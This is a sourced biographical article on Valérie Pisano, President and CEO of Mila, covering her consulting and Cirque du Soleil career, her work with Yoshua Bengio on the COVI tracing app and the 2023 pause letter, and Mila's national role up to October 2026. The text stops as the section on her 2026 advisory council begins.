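# Valérie Pisano: her career and how she came to lead Mila

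## Who is Valérie Pisano, and what is Mila?

Valérie Pisano is the President and Chief Executive Officer of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, a non-profit research institute in Montreal. She has run it since May 2018, and Mila's *News and Announcements* still gave her that title in October 2026. She is not a computer scientist, and before Mila she worked as a management consultant and then as Chief Talent Officer of Cirque du Soleil. When Mila (2018) announced her appointment, it described her experience as being in strategy, leadership, talent management and corporate culture. Mila already had an eminent scientist in its founder, Yoshua Bengio, but in early 2018 it had a small budget and did not yet have a management team or a shared building for its researchers. The board chose Pisano, an experienced manager, because putting these in place was management work.

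### The laboratory before the institute

Mila grew out of a university research group. Yoshua Bengio took his doctorate in computer science at McGill University in 1991, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in the United States, and joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993. *Main titles and distinctions*, on his website, dates his laboratory from the same year. It was first called the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs, or LISA. According to Mila's rules for the use of its name, the group was then briefly called MILA, for Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, before it became Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in 2017.

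Soon after Pisano took office, La Caisse, which manages Quebec's public pension funds, published an interview article, *Mila*, that gives a different founding date, 2009. The article doesn't link that date to any event. Bengio's year-by-year list of his posts has no founding or merger in 2009, and Mila's account of its names has no change then. So 1993 is the safer date for the laboratory, and 2017 for the institute that Pisano came to run.

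The group specialised in deep learning, a way of building AI in which networks with many layers learn patterns from data. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and training adjusts the connections over a very large number of examples until the network gives useful answers. *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017) discusses deep learning alongside Canada's other strength, reinforcement learning, in which a program earns a reward when it does something right and a penalty when it makes a mistake.

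Alan Bernstein, then president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), told Smith that the field had gone through an "AI winter" in which other computer scientists saw its researchers as fringe figures. CIFAR backed some of them anyway, including Bengio. The Montreal group later made its name with results that include several early papers in Mila's *Core Expertise*. These papers are on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a network can compute with them, and on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second tries to detect them. Mila naturally presents its own history favourably, but Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another founder of the field, also credited Bengio with a major role in the methods that sharply improved Google's translations.

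In 2017 the group, until then one university's laboratory, became part of a new institute with the Université de Montréal and McGill as partners. Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and HEC Montréal, a business school, joined in what Mila calls close collaboration. Of the 15 senior academic members in Mila's *Annual Report 2018–2019* (2020), six came from the Université de Montréal, six from McGill, two from HEC Montréal and one from Polytechnique. Two of the McGill professors, Joëlle Pineau and Doina Precup, worked on reinforcement learning, in which the older group had less expertise. Bengio wrote in the same report that sharing premises let the teams work where their fields meet.

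### Mila's place in the national strategy

Much of the partnership's momentum came from federal money. On 30 March 2017 the Department of Finance Canada (2017), in *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, announced $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.) CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* describes the plan as the first national AI strategy in the world. CIFAR was to deliver it through three centres: Mila, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii had been training students for some 15 years, while the Vector Institute launched on the day of the announcement, with the finance minister attending.

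The strategy's main purpose was to keep researchers in Canada. Amii's executive director told Smith that his institute had trained students for years but had no places for them in the country, and Precup said that three years earlier she would not have advised her doctoral graduates to look for research jobs there. CIFAR responded with funded research chairs, which Bernstein estimated would be enough to hire 40 to 50 senior people across the three centres. In return, the centres were to do more research, train more students and help companies grow around them.

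Mila researchers received nearly half of the first chairs, 14 of the 29 that CIFAR announced in December 2018. In its first annual report, Mila put its share at 20 out of 46. The federal government has since added two larger rounds of funding, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In June 2026 it announced a successor strategy called "AI for All". Mila, Amii and Vector remain the three national institutes, according to Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026).

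### A non-profit with a board and four tasks

Pisano's post exists because Mila became a separate corporation. Unlike a university laboratory, which a professor can run, a corporation needs directors, accounts and an executive.

Mila has given two dates for becoming a non-profit organisation. In a statement of 9 July 2018, Mila (2018) wrote that it had done so in July 2017, but its "about" page gives 2018. Its financial accounts support the earlier date, since its first financial year lasted 255 days and ended on 31 March 2018, so it began around 20 July 2017. The later date may refer to when Mila began operating in earnest, as it did very little in those first months.

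The push for a stronger institute also came from Quebec. In May 2017 Pierre Boivin, the head of the investment firm Claridge, agreed to chair a committee with Guy Breton, rector of the Université de Montréal, that would propose an AI strategy to the provincial government. Boivin later wrote that their first aim was to secure the growth and long-term survival of academic AI research in the province, and they planned to do this through Mila. The committee delivered its report on 27 May 2018 and proposed up to $80 million for the institute. By then Boivin was also chairman of Mila's board. Mila disclosed both roles, which show that a small group of people designed, financed and oversaw the new institute.

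Mila (2018) named the 12 members of that board on 16 May 2018, two days after an interim board had elected them. Six came from universities and six from business and finance:

- The university members were two each from the Université de Montréal and McGill, and one each from Polytechnique Montréal and Université Laval.
- The others were Boivin, the head of La Caisse, a venture capital investor, a partner at the accounting firm EY, the founder of the medical AI company Imagia, and an independent corporate director.

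HEC Montréal, one of the four partner schools, had no seat. Université Laval, which was not a partner, had one.

Mila had a four-part mandate that included training, research and technology transfer. It offered degrees for researchers and shorter courses for people who would use AI inside companies, with a professional master's programme and a graduate diploma due to start in autumn 2018. In research, it aimed to stay at the forefront of deep learning and reinforcement learning. Technology transfer meant helping companies apply the results. As an example, Pisano told La Caisse that Mila's researchers had worked with Tootelo Innovation, the company behind a medical appointment service, on an algorithm that used 1,900 variables to predict delays and cut waiting times in participating clinics to about 20 minutes.

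The fourth part, social dialogue, is the hardest to define. In its July 2018 statement, Mila described it as contributing to public discussion and to applications that benefit society. In Pisano's slightly different version for La Caisse, innovations should meet the needs of industry with attention to social and environmental issues. In more concrete work, several Mila researchers helped draft the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles whose final version appeared in December 2018.

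Two of the four tasks, then, lay largely outside the laboratory, and a third went well beyond what a research group normally teaches.

### Money and people around 2018

The public pledges were large for an institute of this size. Quebec committed up to $80 million over five years, and CIFAR was to grant $44 million, partly for chairs. If all of the CIFAR money came from the original $125 million, Mila's share was a little over a third. A separate federal grant of $93.6 million for deep learning research, sometimes mentioned alongside these pledges, went to the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique and HEC Montréal in 2016, before Mila was incorporated.

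What the institute had in hand was far less, as its accounts show.

| | First financial year, to 31 March 2018 (255 days) | Year to 31 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $243,135 | $7,068,990 |
| Government grants within that revenue | $236,425 | $5,966,583 |
| Spending | $243,135 | $6,826,271 |
| Cash at the end of the year | None | $6,441,339 |

Seven weeks before Pisano started, Mila had no cash on its balance sheet. It held a $1.2 million investment certificate, which was offset by an advance of the same amount from another non-profit. Nearly all of its spending up to then had been on general administration.

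A year later, governments supplied about 84 per cent of Mila's revenue. Research contracts and industry sponsorship together brought in roughly $458,000, a small sum for an institute with 19 industrial partners. Mila had received more public money than its revenue shows, because it also held $9.2 million in deferred contributions that it would count as income only in later years. It spent just under $2 million on research and $1.4 million on administration. It spent $56,758, less than one per cent of its spending, on "AI for humanity", the budget line closest to the social part of its mandate. The full amount may have been higher, because salaries elsewhere in the budget may have covered some of that work.

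Quebec continued to fund Mila after the province's government changed in 2018. The new government's first budget included $32.5 million for Mila's growth, and in February 2026 the province granted another $36 million, as Mila (2026) announced.

Mila's headcounts are harder to compare than its accounts, because they may not count the same kinds of professor. In early 2018, Mila put its combined team at 180 people, including nine professors and 140 students. In July it reported 20 professors and 220 student researchers, and by March 2019 it had 306 researchers, including 41 professors. The number of professors had risen more than fourfold in about a year, but only 15 of the 41 were senior academic members. Another 18 were associates, and eight worked in industry, at companies such as Google and Microsoft. If the original nine were all senior members, the comparable increase was from nine to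 15, which is still fast for a university field in which every employer was hiring.

In January 2019 Mila moved into a shared space of 90,000 square feet in the Mile-Ex district, with room for company laboratories and start-ups. Research Money's *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* reported that more than 375 Mila members and 125 researchers and experts from partner organisations were expected to work there. By that March, Mila had acquired $9 million in physical assets, up from none a year earlier, mostly from fitting out the space.

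### President and scientific director

Mila divides its leadership between two people. The President and CEO heads the organisation and is responsible for its strategy, staff and partnerships, while the scientific director heads the research. In 2018 Pisano was President and CEO and Bengio was scientific director, both appointed by the board.

Pisano's and Bengio's separate messages in the first annual report give a fair picture of how they divided the work. Pisano wrote about moving several hundred researchers into one building, hiring people for finance, communications, events and partnerships, working with the two governments and signing up companies. Bengio wrote about academic freedom and open science, which lines of research to combine, and how many students the professors could properly supervise. He also hoped that closer work on learning agents would make researchers think harder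 about the harm some advances might do. Both counted recruiting professors among the year's successes, since a new professor needs both a scientific case and a budget.

When Bengio's successor took over in September 2025, Mila (2025) explained that the scientific director chairs the institute's Scientific Council and sets the strategic direction of its research. Bengio told Mila (2025) that he gave up the post because its administrative obligations were hard to reconcile with his newer work on AI safety.

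In the La Caisse interview, Pisano said one of her first challenges would be to get all the players working towards the same goals "even if they have different perspectives". In 2018 those players included four universities with their own rectors and budgets, two governments that wanted jobs as well as science, and companies competing with Mila for researchers.

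## What did she do before Mila?

Before Mila, Pisano worked for the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, Mobius Leadership Canada and Cirque du Soleil. She worked mostly on how organisations choose, develop and lead their people. She had no documented job in AI before 2018.

Most of her biographies list these jobs without dates. The exception is *Board of Directors*, a page from Énergir, the Quebec gas company on whose board she sits. It lists her at McKinsey from 2005 to 2014, at Mobius Leadership Canada from 2014 to 2016 and at Cirque from 2016 to 2018.

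Other organisations confirm parts of this sequence. When Mila announced her appointment, it also dated her Cirque post from 2016. Chartwell (2026), a retirement-home operator whose board she sits on, told its investors that she spent "close to a decade" at McKinsey, which fits Énergir's nine years. But only Énergir gives 2005 as her starting year or mentions the job at Mobius Leadership Canada. It gives years without months, so there may have been short breaks between jobs.

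### Finance and economics at HEC Montréal

Pisano earned both her degrees at HEC Montréal, which later became one of Mila's partner schools. Her master's was in applied economics. Chartwell lists her bachelor's degree as finance, while Énergir lists it as "administration, finance and the economy". These are probably the same business degree, with finance as her main subject.

Applied economics uses economic models and statistics to study practical questions, such as how a tax changes what people buy. A master's student in the field normally learns to work with data, so Pisano probably had more quantitative training than the phrase "talent management" suggests. Her published biographies do not give a date for either degree.

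### McKinsey, 2005 to 2014

McKinsey advises companies and governments on how to run their organizations. Pisano worked in its Canadian business, according to *Portrait de Valérie Pisano*, Mila's current biography of her. Chartwell lists her speciality as "Organization and Transformation work".

In consulting, organisation work covers who reports to whom in a company, who makes which decisions, and how the company recruits and promotes people. Transformation work covers large changes, such as those that follow a merger or a new strategy. The client remains in charge, and the consultants help its managers plan the change and carry it out, which often means persuading reluctant staff.

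None of her biographies names a client or project from her time at McKinsey, or gives the rank she reached. Canada's Top 40 Under 40's *Advisory Board*, a page from an awards programme that she advises, connects her work there with an interest in how people can adapt to AI and benefit from it. Mila's biography makes a similar connection. Both texts date from well after she took over Mila, so they are better evidence of how she is presented now than of what she worked on as a consultant.

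It is unclear when Pisano's career began. In May 2018 Mila credited her with 15 years of experience, which would mean she started in 2003. She used the same figure when she told La Caisse that she had spent the last 15 years helping people, "especially in complex and rapidly changing situations". But the dated record of her career starts in 2005, and no source names an earlier job.

Pisano started her career at McKinsey after her master's, according to The PNR's podcast page *Expanding creativity with Valerie Pisano, President & CEO @ MILA* (2021) and *Valérie Pisano*, a page from Future Earth, an international sustainability research network. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably copy the same biography and should count as a single source.

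Other biographies give different totals:

| Source | Experience stated | Years since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Mila, 2018 | 15 years in strategy, leadership, talent management and corporate culture | 13 |
| The PNR, 2021 | Over 10 years in talent, leadership, diversity and organisational dynamics | 16 |
| Chartwell, 2026 | 20 years in management, strategy, leadership and organisational dynamics | 21 |
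| Mila, current biography | Over 20 years in managing growth | 21 |

Only the 2018 figure of 15 years is too high for a career that began in 2005. The simplest explanation is that someone rounded 13 up to 15. She could also have had an earlier job that her biographies leave out, since Chartwell gave her age as 49 in April 2026, which puts her in her late twenties in 2005. Or she could have joined McKinsey in 2003, but that would mean 11 years there, which doesn't fit well with "close to a decade".

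### Mobius Leadership Canada and the Mobius Bias Project

In 2014 Pisano left McKinsey and became executive director of Mobius Leadership Canada. Énergir gives her title and dates there but does not describe her work. Executive directors normally run an organisation from day to day. If she did, this was her first documented post running one, four years before Mila. It is not known how many people she led.

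Mobius Leadership Canada's name suggests a firm that trains and coaches managers. Mobius Executive Leadership does this kind of work, and its *Our Firm* describes programmes for executives that draw on research into adult development, organisational learning and team behaviour. Mobius Leadership Canada may be its Canadian branch, but no available source connects the two.

The Mobius Bias Project is better documented. According to Mila, Pisano co-founded it in 2014 to encourage discussion of women's leadership in business. The PNR adds that it did so "by exploring unconscious bias", meaning the judgements people make about others without noticing. A manager may see the same behaviour as decisive in a man and abrasive in a woman, and promote the man while believing the choice was fair. A rule against discrimination may not change that decision, because the manager does not intend to discriminate.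 Projects of this kind try to make people aware of their bias first.

Chartwell describes the project more broadly, as an initiative for greater diversity in organisations. This fits the other accounts, since Mila's 2018 announcement also presented her work on women's leadership as part of a wider commitment to inclusion. None of these organisations names her co-founders or reports what the project achieved.

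The project was probably connected with Mobius Leadership Canada, since they share an unusual name and Pisano started at the firm in the year she co-founded the project. It may have been part of the firm's work or a separate venture that borrowed its name. The connection is undocumented, as Énergir lists her job at the firm but not the project, and the biographies that mention the project omit the job.

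The CEO Series' *Valérie Pisano, President and CEO of Mila*, an undated page for a podcast hosted by Karl Moore of McGill University, almost certainly misdescribes the project as "a new initiative tackling biases in AI". Bias in AI is a different problem, in which a system treats some groups of people worse than others, often because of the examples it learned from. If the description were right, Pisano would have been working on AI four years before she joined Mila.

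The dates count against it, because Pisano was already head of Mila when she recorded the podcast, so the project was at least four years old and no longer new. Mila and The PNR, in 2018 and 2021, described the project as being about women in leadership, and Mila still does. In *How successful leaders change the world*, Moore (2020) introduced another interview with her and listed unconscious bias among its subjects, next to personal growth and embracing challenges, but did not mention AI. Whoever wrote the podcast page probably saw the word "bias" beside the name of an AI institute and connected the two.

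### Cirque du Soleil, 2016 to 2018

Pisano's last job before Mila was as Chief Talent Officer of Cirque du Soleil, the Montreal company known for its acrobatic shows. A chief talent officer is the executive responsible for recruiting, developing and retaining staff. Mila described her as responsible for the "experience and engagement" of Cirque's 3,500 employees and artists, meaning what it was like to work there and how committed they felt to the company. Most of them would have reported to someone else.

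Énergir gives the fullest account of the work, which she did alongside the chief executive and senior management. She helped recruit the company's officers, its most senior managers. She also developed "high-potential talent", which usually means identifying people who could fill senior posts in a few years and preparing them through training and assignments. In addition, she worked on changing how teams worked together and managed change in the company. Énergir says she played a key role in this work, but it has little reason to criticize its own director, and it gives no results, such as how many people stayed or how the new officers performed.

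Much of this was close to her consulting work, but at McKinsey she had advised other companies' managers, whereas at Cirque she was a manager herself and had to work with the people she helped to hire. She also had to deal with both performers and office staff. Mila similarly has both researchers, whose work a manager from outside the field cannot easily judge, and support staff. The comparison is limited, because professors, unlike acrobats, have academic freedom and usually a university post of their own.

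Pisano's documented career before Mila was at McKinsey, Mobius and Cirque. No dated source lists a role for her at C2 Montréal, a business conference in the city.

Cirque's workforce was about 19 times the size of Mila's team in early 2018. Pisano had worked under a chief executive at Cirque, where departments were already established. As Mila's chief executive, she would have to create most of the departments herself.

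## How was she appointed, and how has she worked with Yoshua Bengio?

Pierre Boivin, the chairman of Mila's board, and Yoshua Bengio announced Pisano's appointment on 3 May 2018, and she took up the post on 21 May. Mila's permanent board dates only from 14 May, so the interim board probably chose her. Boivin and Bengio did not describe the search or name other candidates in the announcement.

Boivin and Bengio described the job a little differently in Mila's announcement, as might be expected of an investor and a scientist. Boivin said that Mila "must drive the rise of artificial intelligence and economic development in Quebec" and that its mission went beyond academic work. He was confident that Pisano, with Mila's researchers, staff and partners, would help it meet those ambitions. Bengio said she would help Mila grow and become stronger, first as a research organisation and then as a catalyst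 for the industry. Both wanted a bigger institute with closer ties to business, and neither spoke of her directing research.

Communications staff often draft such quotations, so the quotations are a better guide to Mila's public position than to what the two men told her in private. Pisano's interview with La Caisse soon after the appointment is more informative about her own aims.

### What she hoped to do

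Pisano told La Caisse that AI was "the most important human change that we will experience" and that Montreal had a chance to influence it. She presented the job as a continuation of her earlier work and did not claim a long-standing interest in the technology.

Pisano wanted Mila's partners to work towards the same goals, and she wanted a pleasant, stimulating workplace where researchers could exchange ideas with one another and with companies. She said Mila would be small compared with the centres that the United States and China were building, so Montreal would have to be creative and bring all its players together. These managerial concerns fit what Boivin and Bengio had said about the post.

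She was frank about how much Mila owed to Bengio, whose reputation attracted researchers and kept them in Montreal. She called him "the person who brought so many AI specialists to Montréal" and said the challenge now was to maintain and broaden that pool of talent. This dependence on one scientist was plainly a risk for an institute that had just set out to become permanent, though she did not call it one.

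Part of her answer was Mila's short courses for non-researchers. She compared AI with information technology, where experts had once been scarce but every major company now had its own team. Another part was the new building, where La Caisse would have a zone for small companies it had invested in. Their staff could work there for a time alongside Mila's researchers and learn how to build AI into their businesses.

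La Caisse was not a neutral interviewer, because its head sat on Mila's board and the article also promoted La Caisse's own zone in the building. The interview is good evidence of what Pisano set out to do, but it can't show whether she succeeded.

### The COVI app, 2020

Pisano and Bengio's best-documented joint project is COVI, a smartphone app for tracing the spread of Covid-19. In ordinary contact tracing, health workers ask an infected person whom they have met and then warn those people. This takes a lot of staff, and patients forget meetings or cannot name strangers they stood next to in a shop. An app can record these meetings automatically.

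Bengio and Moayed proposed the idea without Pisano in *Peer-to-peer AI-tracing of COVID-19*, which Bengio published on his blog on 23 March 2020. He argued that simple social distancing worked but was "brutal and economically very damaging". The two wanted volunteers to develop the tool in the open, with legal experts helping to set up a trust to look after the data. Mila then put together a team of about 50 people.

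By May the plan was far more detailed. As Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *COVI White Paper*, described it, the app would work in these steps:

1. Phones with the app would detect one another by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and record how close their owners came and for how long.
2. Users would enter personal details such as existing illnesses, occupation and new symptoms.
3. A machine-learning model would combine all this with the risk levels of the people each user had met. It would estimate how likely the user was to have the virus, when the infection might have happened and how contagious the person would be on each day.
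4. The phone would pass changes in risk on to the user's contacts, so one person's new symptoms could raise another's estimated risk before either had a test result.
5. Users would receive advice that public health authorities had approved, but not the risk figure itself, because people might react badly to a number.

Most other tracing apps could tell people only whether they had been near someone who had tested positive. COVI's designers wanted it to give graded advice and to help governments decide when to relax restrictions. For the second purpose, users could choose to share data without their names attached, and an independent non-profit would hold it. The record of each user's contacts would stay on their phone by default. The designers accepted that governments would have less direct control over the epidemic, because the app needed many users to work well and people who distrusted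 it would not install it.

Pisano was one of the white paper's 25 authors. She is listed fifteenth, but the order is roughly alphabetical after the first two names, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed. Six authors were contacts for particular subjects, including Bengio for machine learning and Richard Janda of McGill for general questions, but Pisano was not one of them. Mila's biography of her lists no other publication. Given her job and background, she more likely helped to organise the project than to design the model, though the paper doesn't specify who did what.

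Her public role in the COVI app is clearer. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators unveil the name* credited the app to a team led by Bengio and quoted Pisano as saying it would protect privacy and help the authorities lift social distancing safely. She and Bengio also presented COVI together on *Tout le monde en parle*, a Quebec television talk show, according to The Post Millennial's *Quebec considering a new contact tracing app for use in containing coronavirus*, which cited CBC News. Pisano said at the time that her team was working with several cities and provinces and with the federal government.

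She also spoke for the project, telling The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, that BlackBerry was testing the app's security and that Mila had delivered a trial version to the federal government in late May. To address privacy concerns, Mila recruited two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, to head the separate organisation that would oversee the data.

That was not enough for the federal government. On 4 June Patriquin (2020), in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute’s COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, reported that Ottawa would not endorse COVI. An unnamed source told him that officials were uneasy about the amount of data involved and that several provinces preferred a simpler app built on a framework from Apple and Google. The two approaches differed as follows:

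| | COVI | Apps on the Apple and Google framework |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Proximity, age, gender, location and medical history | Proximity only |
| What users would learn | Advice that varied with their estimated risk | Whether they had been near an infected person |
| iPhones | 4s and later | 6s and later for full use |

Patriquin cited an Oxford study that found the simpler kind of app less accurate than apps using the protocols of Britain's National Health Service. He said COVI drew on those protocols. The study supported Mila's case for collecting more data, but it did not test COVI. Janda, who sat on the project's steering committee, thought Mila might have the better technology and recalled that the Betamax video format had lost to VHS.

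Pisano was more diplomatic, saying, "The government has chosen another technology and we're okay with that." Mila was still talking to the Quebec government, and Bengio believed the team could make COVI compatible with the simpler system.

A week later, on 11 June, the two published a joint statement, *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, on Bengio's blog. He signed it as founder and scientific director and she as chief executive. They accepted the decision and acknowledged that the project had raised questions about effectiveness, governance and privacy. They also defended the project, writing that the team had built a tool to predict risk and had started a public discussion that helped governments decide. They ended with a passage from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and president, on hope as the ability to work for something because it is good and not only because it may succeed.

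Mila had a working trial version of the app, but the public never used it, so nobody could measure whether it would have prevented infections. The public debate did take place, although much of it consisted of objections to the app.

About two weeks after turning COVI down, the federal government announced the app it would back instead (Syed, Patriquin and colleagues, 2020, *COVID-19 roundup*). On 14 July Bengio and colleagues added a note to the white paper saying that they would not release COVI to the public, because competing apps would divide users. They planned to publish the code and models for researchers and other governments. The following month the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a separate organisation, published a critical response to the white paper. The institute called the team's analysis of the risks "excellent" and hoped to draw lessons for tracing apps elsewhere.

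COVI failed as a public health tool, but it shows how Pisano and Bengio worked together under pressure. Bengio started the project and led the science, while Pisano explained it to the public and reported on the work with governments and companies. They appeared on television together and made a joint statement after COVI was rejected.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Nearly three years later, Pisano and Bengio both signed an open letter about AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published it a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most advanced language model. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

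The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research, so most work at an institute like Mila could have continued.

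Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) confirms that Bengio signed the letter on 29 March. On the same day, Patriquin's *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt* (2023) reported that Pisano had confirmed he signed knowingly. Her confirmation mattered because the early list of signatories was unreliable. The names of Bill Gates and OpenAI head Sam Altman had appeared on it and then disappeared, and other people listed said they had never signed.

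The evidence that Pisano herself signed is weaker. *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a reprint on the trade site EMSNow, lists "Valerie Pisano, President & CEO, MILA" among the signatories, along with Bengio. Neither Mila's headline nor Patriquin's report names her as a signatory, and since some early names were false, a reprinted list is not conclusive. But she probably did sign, because she was speaking to a reporter about whether a signature was genuine and would have had good reason to object if someone had added her name without permission.

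The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts, including Bengio, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter*. Other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Pisano's signature would show that she publicly agreed with Bengio, but not that they worked on the letter together, as they had on COVI.

Pisano discussed why leading figures in AI wanted a temporary pause, and what the new tools meant for workers, in *Valérie Pisano on the Rise of AI and ChatGPT*, a Conference Board of Canada podcast. Explaining a scientific dispute to employers was similar to her role during COVI.

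### Bengio's departure and LawZero

The companies did not pause. Bengio concluded that public warnings were not enough, and in spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety research, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The team wanted to build an AI model that could predict and explain things without manipulating people or having a stake in the outcome. BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* connects the project with Bengio's fear that AI agents, which act on their own, could pose "catastrophic" risks if companies developed them irresponsibly.

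LawZero's *Valerie Pisano*, a short biography of her as a board member, states that Mila incubated LawZero. Incubation usually means giving a new organisation space, staff or administrative help until it can operate independently. LawZero does not specify what Mila provided or what Pisano did personally. As Mila's chief executive, she was at least responsible for the arrangement, but the science was Bengio's.

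Bengio was still Mila's scientific director when this work began, and he found the two roles hard to combine. On 28 March 2025 he stepped down as director and became Founder and Scientific Advisor, a post Mila created for him. He stayed at Mila, kept his research chair and his seat on its Scientific Council, and continued to supervise dozens of students at the Université de Montréal.

In Mila's announcement, Pisano thanked Bengio for his "vision and exceptional leadership", which she said had made Mila one of the most renowned AI institutes in the world. She also credited him with attracting new generations of researchers. Most of this is standard praise for a departing founder. The remark about researchers has more substance because she had told La Caisse the same thing seven years earlier, when she was new to the job and had named keeping that talent as a challenge.

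The board appointed Laurent Charlin, an associate professor at HEC Montréal, as interim scientific director. Mila announced that his appointment was effective 28 March, but BetaKit reported that he started in May. A committee of seven then began looking for a permanent director, starting with Mila's professors.

Hugo Larochelle took over in September 2025. He had done his doctorate with Bengio and later led Google's AI research lab in Montreal. He told BetaKit that he wanted to maintain the quality of Mila's research, help professors and students bring their work to market, and support new companies. He described himself as "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely. His plans resembled what Boivin had wanted from the institute in 2018, while Bengio was now spending more of his time on the dangers of AI.

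Pisano and Bengio led Mila together for just under seven years. She then continued as chief executive, with Larochelle as her scientific counterpart. Larochelle also chaired the Scientific Council, on which Bengio, his former supervisor, kept a seat.

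## What is her role now, and what other posts does she hold?

Pisano still runs Mila. On 8 October 2026, Mila referred to her as its President and CEO when it announced closer research cooperation with Inria, France's national computer science institute. Mila's biography of her gives the same title and is recent enough to mention an appointment she received on 2 October.

Outside Mila, she advises the Prime Minister of Canada on AI and sits on the board of LawZero. She is also a director of the seniors' housing operator Chartwell and the gas distributor Énergir.

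### The institute in 2026

Mila says its community has close to 2,000 researchers and professionals, and it has more than 150 industrial partners. The community figure is hard to compare with the headcounts from Pisano's first year because Mila does not define who counts as a professional. Mila's French-language annual report, *Rapport d’impact 2024-25*, gives narrower counts that are easier to compare with the early ones.

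| | Pisano's first year | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| Student researchers | 220 (July 2018) | 1,222 (October 2025) |
| Professors | 41 (March 2019) | 197 (2025) |
| Industrial partners | 19 (2018–19) | More than 150 (2026) |
| Revenue | $7.1 million (2018–19) | $57.2 million (2024–25) |

The student figures are the most reliable comparison. The number of students grew to about five and a half times its earlier level in a little over seven years, or roughly 27 per cent a year. The early count of professors included associates and people working in industry, and the later one probably does too. Professors and students together came to 1,419 in 2025. The rest of the 2,000 are presumably staff, postdoctoral researchers and people who have joined since.

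Mila counted 176 partners in 2025, and its current figure is "more than 150" industrial partners. This is not good evidence of a decline, because the current figure is only a minimum and the 176 may include other kinds of organisation.

Revenue was about eight times what it had been in 2018–19, and Mila spent slightly less than it took in, at $54.7 million.

### What she wants Mila to do

The impact report opens with a message from Pisano, Larochelle and Boivin, who still chaired the board, so the priorities in it are the institute's as much as hers. The main priority, in Mila's English version, is to speed up "the translation of research into practical applications", above all by helping researchers start Canadian companies. The other is to teach people about AI, combining technical skill with critical thinking about its place in society.

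Mila had already done a good deal of both. Its researchers had founded 53 start-ups, 12 of them in the past year, and a new programme called Impulsion gave Canadian start-ups subsidised access to AI experts for short research projects. Mila also advised more than 40 small and medium-sized companies, with money from the National Research Council of Canada, and 9,677 people took part in its programmes and conferences on responsible AI. These figures don't measure whether the companies became more productive or what the participants learned.

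Academic research remained a large part of the institute's work, with 657 projects under way and 725 peer-reviewed papers in about a year.

Much of Pisano's job is dealing with governments and partners. In September 2025 Mila co-organised ALL IN, a Montreal conference with more than 6,500 participants, where Mila's leaders met the federal ministers for AI and industry and Quebec's economy minister. At the next ALL IN, a year later, she was negotiating with the federal government over funding for a new task.

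### Mila's part in the national strategy

That task came from "AI for All", the national strategy that the federal government launched on 4 June 2026. The strategy starts from the view that Canada is good at AI research but poor at using the results. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, only 12 per cent of the country's businesses used AI to produce goods or provide services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized companies the share was about 8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in Germany. Canada also ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy in an international study.

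The government wants to raise business use to 60 per cent by 2034. It organised the strategy around three aims:

- **Trust** covers privacy and online safety laws, work on AI safety, and common standards with allied countries.
- **Opportunity** covers free AI training for all Canadians and help for companies and public services that want to adopt AI.
- **Sovereignty** means that Canada should depend less on foreign companies for computing power and AI systems. The government plans to build a supercomputer by 2031 and help Canadian AI companies grow.

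McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that the strategy brought more than $200 million in new commitments to Mila, Amii, the Vector Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute together. Amii took on a $13 million national literacy programme, and Mila took on open-source AI, models that people can usually download, alter and use for free.

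On 17 September Pisano confirmed that Mila was negotiating federal funds for this work, as McLauchlan reported in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, would not give a final figure but said it was "in the tens of millions".

Mila's partner is Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The two had already agreed to do research together, and on the day of Solomon's remarks Mozilla announced a joint open-source initiative with government support. Pisano had presented the earlier agreement as a way for Canada to lead on trustworthy AI as well as on capability. She told Mozilla that open, trustworthy AI was a higher standard and not a compromise on ambition.

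Open models suit sovereignty because a Canadian company can run one on its own computers without depending on a foreign supplier to keep the service going. But the company still needs the computers, and Canada imports nearly all of the specialised chips. Mila has also joined a plan for a $250 million sovereign AI research hub.

### The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

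On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Pisano to a new council that advises him on AI. It has 13 members, whom the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists by name only. Riehl (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, and the Canadian Press described their backgrounds:

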